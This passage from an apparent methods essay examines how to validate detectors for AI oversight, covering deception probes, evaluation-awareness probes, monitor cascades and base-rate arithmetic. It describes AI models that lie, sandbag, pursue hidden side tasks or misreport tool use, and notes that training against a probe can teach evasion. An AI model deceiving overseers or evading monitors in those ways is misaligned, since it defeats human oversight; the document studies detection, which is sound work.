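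Human raters and models can also make the same mistake. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge from transcripts of speed dates how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations negative words weakly predicted attraction. This shared mistake would have looked like convergence in a matrix containing only coders and a judge, and only the predictive evidence exposed it.

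An easy precaution is to test how well features other than the concept predict the labels. Chen and colleagues did this for five public sets of labels used to test LLM judges and found that surface form alone, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. For coercion, researchers could test how well message length and a list of angry words predict the coders' codes, and report the detector's result alongside that figure.

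Pita proposes splitting a concept into separate questions, having the model answer each one with a supporting passage, and combining the answers by a written rule. Pita has not yet demonstrated the method, and a probe can't point to supporting passages. But researchers can edit messages to change the answer to one of the codebook's four questions about coercion at a time. If the score stays high after "I'll tell HR" becomes "the auditors will tell HR", the detector isn't distinguishing threats from warnings.

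## Does the reading hold when prompts, models or settings change?

A detector's scores depend partly on choices made in building it, which editing messages doesn't test. Two teams could start from the same definition of coercion, write different training prompts and end up with probes that score the same message differently. Either probe might also fail on a new kind of threat or on the next version of the model. Content analysts check whether different coders using the same codebook assign the same codes, and a detector needs a similar check across prompts, models and settings.

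### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for finding out which of these choices matter. Lee Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, set it out with three colleagues in a 1972 book. Suppose researchers want to compare several language models on some trait. They use a pair of prompts to build a probe for each model, then test the probe on a set of items. The theory treats each score as a sum:

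score = average + model + prompt + item + (model × prompt) + (model × item) + (prompt × item) + remainder

The model part is how far a model differs from the others regardless of prompt or item, which is what the researchers want to know. The prompt part covers prompts that raise or lower every model's score equally, which doesn't affect the ranking. The model × prompt part is an interaction, where a prompt raises some models' scores more than others', which can change the ranking.

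If researchers score every model with every prompt on every item, they can estimate the variance (σ²) of each part. The generalizability coefficient then shows how dependable a comparison of models would be with k prompts and n items:

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × prompt)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(remainder)/(k × n)]

It ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a conventional target. In an invented example, the four variances are 1, 9, 1 and 4, in the order of the formula.

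| Prompts | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.81 |

Testing more items with only one prompt barely helps, because it only measures more precisely how the models differ under that prompt. The difference may reverse under another prompt, which can't be detected without testing other prompts.

### One concept, 36 pairs of prompts

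Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this method to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Researchers build such a probe much like a persona vector, from the difference between a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Two published studies had used such probes to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and found opposite trends.

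Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, all with the same task text. Noël then tested how well each probe separated 400 items labelled as testing or real use. The score is how far the AUROC lies from 0.5 at the model's best layer, so 0.217 means an AUROC of either 0.717 or 0.283. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs that share the same test prompt, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team.

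| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with (log) size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with model size using the first prompt, but shrinks using the last. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and both published results fall within their range. Correlations based on four models are usually very noisy. But when Noël split the items into halves, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the 36 pairs, so the differences between prompts are mostly real.

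Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. For one pair of prompts and one sample of items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54, because the model × prompt variance was 13 times the model × item variance. Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would raise the coefficient to 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, but with the differences measured in these four models, adding prompts alone would never raise it that far.

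The probes' directions also depended on the prompts. Two probes built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks pointed almost exactly the same way, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions). Probes built from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Small technical choices, such as which layers to search and which tokens to leave out, also had a large effect. When Noël included 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

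The exact figures apply to a narrow case. The 0.8% comes from four small models in one family, and evaluation awareness was the only concept that went through the full analysis. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the correlations again had both signs, but the coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried different versions of the question they append before reading their deception probes. The choice changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more. That question is asked when the probe is used, though, whereas Noël varied the prompts used to create probes.

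A developer with one fixed coercion probe for one model can still validate it directly against human coders. Noël's result matters when the developer claims that one model is more coercive than another, or that the probe measures coercion rather than one team's way of prompting for it. To support the second claim, the developer could build ten probes from independently written prompts, run them all on the same messages, and calculate how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between the messages.

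### New kinds of lie

Researchers have tested deception detectors in new settings more thoroughly than detectors for any other concept. Kretschmar and colleagues published the main test collection, Liars' Bench, in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

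*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on four of the datasets, using a Mistral model. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe trained on other lies, at two depths in the model, and of a probe trained on half of the same dataset.

| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies, early layer | Trained on other lies, later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
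|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it must convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe usually gives honest answers higher scores than lies. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.87, but a user facing a new kind of lie can't know that they need reversing. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, later tested five linear probes, and each was clearly reversed on at least one new dataset.

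The last column seems to show that the activations contain information the probes missed, but in the bottom row, the wording of the replies could also explain the result. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies in this dataset denied knowing the answer. A rule that only checks the reply's text for such a denial would have an AUROC of 0.92. They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, their main directions, built from honest and deceptive role-play, separated the two groups no better than random directions could. A direction built from questions that the model could or could not answer did separate them, and it did so on a second model and narrowly on a third.

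von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on texts where truth and some nuisance attribute point in opposite directions. In one test, the model has to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round ones, so the true answer disobeys the instruction and the false one follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. A new linear probe passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, which suggests that some failures come from the training examples rather than from any limit of linear probes.

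### Detectors that answer a question

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer, after reading a transcript, whether they had lied. These detectors use the model's own answer, unlike probes, which compute a score from its activations.

The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, such as playing a company's spokesperson or pretending to be bad at chess. They asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, the second was a possible lie, and GPT-5 reviewed it with full information about the case. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a text differently when it is presented as the model's own. One reason for the corrections is that models sometimes change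 their answers at random, and the original labels counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophantic.

The new labels are better, but they have had little human checking. One person labelled ten examples in most categories, and GPT-5's labels matched 60% to 100% of that person's, depending on the category.

On the kinds of lie used in training, the detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds of lie, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Random labelling errors probably don't explain the gap, because the detectors reached 0.95 with labels made in the same way. Consistent errors might explain it if they differ from one setting to another.

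Detectors seem to have transferred when the lies looked similar. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures out of text characters also caught models playing chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the model pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the role-play cases may not be lies, in which case the low score would partly reflect mislabeled cases.

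### When the threshold fails before the ranking

The established type of deception probe classified answers little better than chance on the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary answers, was wrong for these models. A user with some labelled examples from the new setting could move the threshold and recover part of the lost accuracy.

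The probe that reads a model's answer to "did you lie?" seems to have failed because training made the hidden-gender lies harder to detect. When Cooney and colleagues produced the same behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The established probe, by contrast, did poorly even on the prompted version.

Thresholds can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. An influential 2025 study reported that deception probes caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73%.

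### One direction or many?

A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another if the two use different directions in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that carry information about whether an argument is misleading. They trained a probe to recognise misleading arguments, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones.

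All the arguments came from the same sort of task, so the model may store the same information in many places rather than represent 100 kinds of deception. Comparing different lies gives more direct evidence. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) as finding that types of deception can have different representations, though some overlap heavily. For that earlier study, researchers wrote 23 pairs of prompts, most of them for a specific type such as a bluff, a hoax or a partial truth. Another 34 pairs varied only how they described honesty and dishonesty, which helps to separate the effect of the type from the effect of the wording.

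Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specific directions for truth. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. Nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies and on a task where the user expects false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. So a general direction must exist, but training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it.

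The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. This result shows that one probe can cover many known kinds of lie, but not whether it would catch an unfamiliar kind.

### More and broader training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best evidence that training on more data helps with unfamiliar cases. They built a training set from 28 families of transcripts, including games, pressured answers and misreported tool results, and tested the probes on AI agents secretly pursuing a second task. The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. The best AUROC was 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. The probes also had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight models with hidden goals, most of which came from Cooney and colleagues,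 so the earlier failures on such models were not inevitable.

Each smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment shows the value of more examples rather than more variety. When Cooney and colleagues trained the established probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Hopkins and colleagues combined half of their lie types in training and saw no improvement on the other half. Both studies used far fewer examples than Hollinsworth and colleagues, and either simpler probes or a different method, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

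A developer can test whether a coercion probe works on new kinds of threat by leaving one kind out of the training data at a time. If the data include blackmail, threats of dismissal and threats to withhold payment, the developer trains on two of them, tests on the third, and repeats this for each kind. The worst of the three results is a better guide to how the probe will handle a new kind of threat than the result on a random sample of all three. To test wording as well, the developer could leave out everything generated with one set of prompts and test on that.

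### Stable readings can be wrong

A detector might pass all these stability tests and still measure the wrong thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) gives an example in which a language model coded 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation. The model rated each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The senders had also answered survey questions about the same issues.

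The ratings were almost identical across five runs, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99 on all three scales. But their correlations with the senders' own survey answers were only 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety, so the ratings were almost useless for identifying which organisations were most worried about safety.

The model may still have read the submissions correctly. Business associations, for example, expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, and an organisation may well write differently when it is trying to influence a regulator. The researchers would need trained coders to rate the same submissions to find out whether the model's ratings describe the texts. The survey tests whether the ratings describe the senders' attitudes, and five identical runs can't establish either.

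### When a validation expires

A validation result applies to a particular detector, model and kind of text, and some changes make a new check necessary.

The clearest evidence that a reading may not hold when the model changes comes from Ying and colleagues, who compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will work as well after an update, even if it is retrained.

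Much of the human coding can be reused, however. If the detector is meant to detect coercion in texts the model reads, the coders' labels for those texts stay valid, and the developer only has to run the same messages through the new version of the model. With 200 coercive messages and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a fall to 65% would be easy to see. If the detector is meant to detect coercion in what the model writes, coders will need to label a sample of the new version's output.

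Detectors should also be checked again on longer inputs, which give a single token more chances to set off an alarm and may change the model's representations. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work showing that a model's representation of truth can drift very far over a conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a general question about unrequested actions produced false positives on long agent runs, so for those runs they asked specifically about a hidden side task. The specific question worked, but someone monitoring real agents may not know what form the misbehaviour will take. A developer who validated a detector on single messages should have coders label some long conversations, with coercion near the beginning in some and near the end in others.

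Researchers need to check both the detector and the codebook in each new language. The studies above used mostly English text, so they provide little evidence of how well probes work in other languages. Veiled threats also depend on local conventions of politeness, and translating a message may remove an implied threat or add one. Native speakers should first show that they can apply the codebook reliably in their language. Otherwise, when they disagree with the detector, the error could be in either the detector or the codebook.

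Training that rewards a low score is the most serious change, because it can make the detector fail in the cases it was built for. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires, the model can lower its score either by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. Training several versions of a model and keeping the one with the lowest score creates a weaker form of the same problem. Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, but consider doing so an important next step. Until someone has tested a detector under such training, a developer who trains against it should keep a second detector out of training and have coders check the model's statements against facts they can look up.

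## What happens when the concept is rare?

In many of the tests described so far, a large share of the texts contained the concept. In ordinary traffic, coercion or deception may appear in one conversation in a thousand or fewer. At that rate, a detector that does well on a balanced test can raise alarms that are nearly all false, and the people running it may not know how many cases it misses.

### From recall to precision

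Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N conversations, the detector correctly flags πRN and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN, so:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

true alarms : false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The odds that an alarm is true are the odds that a conversation in the traffic contains the concept, multiplied by the ratio of the detector's recall to its false positive rate (R/F). With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, R/F is 95. If half of the conversations contain the concept, the odds that an alarm is true are 95 to 1. If one in 10,000 does, they are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

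| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |

In the last row, a million conversations contain 100 true cases. The detector catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms. Perfect recall would add only five true alarms, so the false positive rate matters far more here. That rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be true.

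Showing that a rate is this low takes a lot of data. If something never happens in n random trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A developer would therefore need about 31,500 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

### A deception probe at a 1% false positive rate

Those detector rates are close to published ones. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Both examples in each training pair contain the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. Before the statement, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a dishonest person in the other. Neither example contains a lie, so the probe can only learn how the instruction changes the activations.

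The researchers then tested the probe on answers that the model wrote itself.

| Test | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who has a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering the manager's direct question about that trade | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Getting hazardous questions wrong on purpose, as instructed | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

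The third AUROC depends on only 24 honest answers. The researchers also left out answers they considered ambiguous, and they acknowledge that this may make the probe look better than it is.

To imitate a monitor, the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of Llama's answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. (This is the 2025 result that fell to 73% after Cooney and colleagues' correction.) When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive answers on both trading tests, although it could still tell them from honest ones reasonably well.

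The false positive rate may be higher than 1% on real traffic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose Alpaca over a collection of real chats because its answers were unlikely to relate to deception, which also makes the probe less likely to flag them by mistake. The probe often flagged honest answers in the test scenarios. In one, an employee confesses to his manager that he exaggerated his role in a project, and the probe gave this confession a higher deception score than almost all the Alpaca answers. The researchers suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception at all.

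Real users write crime novels, prepare for negotiations and ask how to admit wrongdoing. If such conversations make up 5% of traffic, and the probe flags 20% of the harmless ones but 1% of other harmless conversations, the overall false positive rate would be 1.95%. That would be nearly 20,000 false alarms per million conversations.

### The same arithmetic for polygraphs

Governments have faced this problem when trying to detect human liars. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, using a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the same measure as the AUROC, and the council thought 0.90 was higher than polygraphs could be expected to achieve.

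| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The stricter threshold classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

The National Research Council judged the use of polygraphs on criminal suspects differently. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The Council notes that the number of false alarms per true one is about 1,000 times higher at a base rate of one in 1,000 than at one in two. It therefore wanted each use of the polygraph evaluated separately. A deception probe also needs separate evaluation for each use,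 because it may be useful on transcripts that already look suspicious and nearly useless on everything else.

Doctors also screen for uncommon conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. The council noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up, and recommended that a failed test trigger an investigation at most. A developer monitoring a language model can follow up by having a stronger model, and then a person, read the flagged conversation.

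### Passing alarms to a stronger model

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in their work on Gemini probes, using a cascade with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts that score below the lower threshold are treated as harmless, those above the upper threshold are treated as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. The cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report outperforming Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

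If the concept is very rare, most conversations above the upper threshold may be harmless, so it is safer to send those to the second stage as well. How much this helps depends on how often the second model also flags the harmless conversations that the first wrongly flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of short prompts from unrelated traffic, but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. The table applies each of these rates to the 9,999 false alarms from before, and assumes that the second model recognises 91% of the 95 true ones.

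| Second model's false positive rate | True cases left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, as on ordinary prompts | 86 | 30 | 74% |
| 14%, as on look-alikes | 86 | 1,409 | 6% |

The second row is probably closer to what would happen, because conversations that a probe flags by mistake tend to resemble ones that do contain the concept. A developer should therefore measure the second model's error rates on conversations the probe has flagged, since a random sample of traffic would make the model seem much more accurate than it will be in use.

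Nobody reviews the conversations that the probe passes as harmless, so the recall of the whole chain cannot exceed the probe's. Here it falls from 95% for the probe alone to 86% for the chain. A developer who adds a second stage can usually tolerate a lower probe threshold, which sends more conversations to that stage.

Some companies already have people review the cases an AI detector flags. At OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). *ADR* (2026) reports on a similar system that watches for security problems with AI agents in a company. Analysts confirmed 34% of its alerts as malicious or harmful, dismissed 49% as false, and judged the remaining 17% real but harmless, mostly tests of the company's defences by its own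 security staff. Exposed passwords and other credentials were the most common true alerts, while most other kinds of attack were extremely rare, so the 34% is a poor measure of how well the system catches those rarer attacks.

### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

Coders who read only the conversations a detector flags can't tell how many cases it misses. They also have to sample the unflagged conversations, where there may be only one case in tens of thousands.

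Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and coders read all 10,000 and find 100 true cases. They then read 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 3,000, could still be cases. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 3% (100 / 3,100) to 100%.

To show that recall is at least 50%, the coders would have to read about 29,000 unflagged conversations without finding a case. To show that it is at least 80%, they would have to read about 112,000 without finding one.

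The usual estimate of recall is also biased. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which deals with searches for relevant documents, describes the standard method: sample both the flagged and the unflagged documents, estimate the number of relevant ones in each group, and divide the flagged estimate by the total. The bias arises because the result is a ratio of estimates, and it can be very large when the concept is rare. Suppose the detector has missed 990 cases and its recall is 9%. A sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations will contain one of these cases on average, but more than a third of samples will contain none and give an estimate of 100%. The average estimate over many samples would be about 41%.

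Coders' errors can instead make the estimate too high. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as deceptive, they will report about ten cases in their sample of 1,000, which would imply 9,900 missed cases in the whole set. A second coder should therefore check every positive code in the unflagged sample, without knowing what the first one decided.

### Looking for the missed cases

Researchers can divide the unflagged conversations into bands by the detector's score and read a larger share of the bands where cases are likely. They then weight each case they find by the number of conversations in its band divided by the number they read from that band.

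| Score band | Conversations | Read | Cases found | Weight | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Lowest | 890,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 890 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 140 missed cases, which gives a recall of 100 / 240, or 42%. Without the weights, extrapolating from six cases in 3,000 readings would give 1,980 missed cases and a recall of 5%.

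*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this method on notes of a central bank's conversations with firms, where the task was to find paragraphs about wages. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same with ordinary random samples. Both methods gave the right recall on average, about 95%, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 with score bands and 0.034 with ordinary random samples.

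*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the method for online platforms that have to report how much prohibited content they miss. According to the paper, a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still judge each sampled case.

Recall is hard to estimate precisely when a concept is very rare. In the example above, even if coders find no cases in 1,000 conversations from the lowest band, the probe could have missed as many as about 2,700, so recall could again be as low as 3%. Wages are easier to check because paragraphs about them seldom get a low score, but a deception probe may give low scores to the kinds of deception it never learned. Researchers can reduce this risk by forming the bands with a different method, such as an LLM judge or users' complaints, so that cases the probe misses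 may still fall in a band that coders read closely.

Seeding takes much less work. Researchers add known cases to the traffic and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 160 of 200, its recall on those cases is 80%, give or take 5.5 points. But seeded cases cover only what somebody thought to write. If half of real threats are blunt and half are veiled, a detector that catches 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the veiled ones has a recall of 50%, but someone who seeded only blunt threats would report 90%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that the deception in all their tests was relatively blatant, so their recall has the same limitation.

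Seeding also works better for some targets than others. A coercive message pasted into a conversation is a fair test of a detector for coercion in the model's input. A lie pasted in as the model's answer is a weaker test of a detector for the model's own lies, because the model didn't generate it.

Real cases that coders find can also help improve the detector. In tests on spam and honesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse. Cases used for training can't also be used for testing, which forces a hard choice when there are only ten.

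False positives are easier to study because they require almost no labels. If a concept is very rare, nearly every flag on ordinary traffic is a false alarm, so the share of conversations flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.2% of very long ones, but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Developers can use look-alikes such as these harmless cybersecurity conversations to find what to fix, and ordinary traffic to estimate how many alarms reviewers will face. Kramár and colleagues gave errors on ordinary traffic 25 times as much weight as errors on look-alikes when choosing a threshold.

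### Estimating how common the concept is

The share of conversations that a detector flags isn't the base rate, since it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If q is the share flagged, then q = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a language model to read the chain of thought behind responses in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. This monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, OpenAI estimated the monitor's recall at 84% and its precision at 81%.

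The correction needs the false positive rate, which the system card doesn't give. If half of the test set was deceptive, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 20%. The rate on real traffic can't be much above 2.1%, because the monitor flagged only that share of gpt-5-thinking's responses. Even within that limit, the corrected figure depends heavily on the false positive rate one assumes.

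| Assumed false positive rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 28 |

In every row, the newer model deceives less, provided the monitor works equally well on both models. By how much is anyone's guess.

The correction fails when the error rates were measured on a different kind of text than the traffic, and when the concept is rare, even small differences in those rates can cause large errors. Suppose the true base rate is one in 10,000, recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 1%. A developer who thought the false positive rate was 0.9% would estimate a base rate about 12 times too high, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a negative estimate.

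Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowed error rates. Coders label a random sample of the same traffic, and researchers use the sample to correct the detector's total:

estimate = share flagged in all traffic + (share that coders label positive in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose coders had read 2,000 random o3 responses and found 77 deceptive ones, or 3.85%, while the monitor had flagged 110 of them, or 5.5%. The estimate would be 4.8% + 3.85% − 5.5% = 3.15%. This is lower than the coders' figure because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged responses than the traffic as a whole (4.8%). If 69 of the 110 flags were correct, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the coders' labels alone.

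This method works however bad the detector is, as long as the sample is random and the coders are right, but it doesn't solve the problem of rarity. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 will probably contain no cases. If the detector has a 1% false positive rate, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, or 40 times the base rate, because false alarms add far more noise than the detector removes. Later versions of the method give such a detector less weight, but they still need true cases in the sample.

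### Published rates from real traffic

OpenAI has since published much lower rates for narrower kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and used LLM judges to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same judges on its real responses to check the forecasts.

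OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical error across all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the rate after release was 35.2.

The 4.8% and 35 in 100,000 figures differ largely because they measure different things. The 4.8% figure covers many kinds of deception, some of them minor, in an older model. Deception therefore has no single base rate that a developer can put into Bayes' rule. A broad definition may apply to one response in 20, and a narrow one to fewer than one in 1,000. For harassment, the category closest to coercion, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that about 47 in 100,000 responses would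 break the company's policy before any other safeguards were applied.

All these rates count turns that LLM judges flagged. If a judge wrongly flagged 30 in 100,000 harmless turns, most of a reported rate of 35 per 100,000 would be false alarms. Comparing forecasts with later measurements wouldn't reveal this, because the same judge produced both, and a constant rate of false alarms would make the forecasts look more accurate. Human coders could check for false alarms by reading a few hundred of the flagged turns in each category.

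Even a large sample may contain no examples of the rarest behaviour for human coders to read. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model did something dangerous once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including an example. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests designed to provoke such failures. These tests can show that a model is capable of the failures, but not how often they happen.

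## How much agreement is enough for oversight?

Suppose a coercion detector agrees with trained coders at a kappa of 0.70. A company might use it to choose which messages a reviewer reads, where a wrong flag wastes a few minutes, or to suspend the people who wrote them, where a wrong flag means somebody loses their account. The same kappa could be good enough for the first use and far too low for the second, but the usual cut-offs don't depend on how the detector is used.

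### The conventional cut-offs

Content analysts commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Krippendorff and his colleagues adopted these thresholds as a working policy for the study of television violence described earlier, and other researchers then began using them. The biostatisticians Landis and Koch published their verbal scale for kappa in 1977.

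| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
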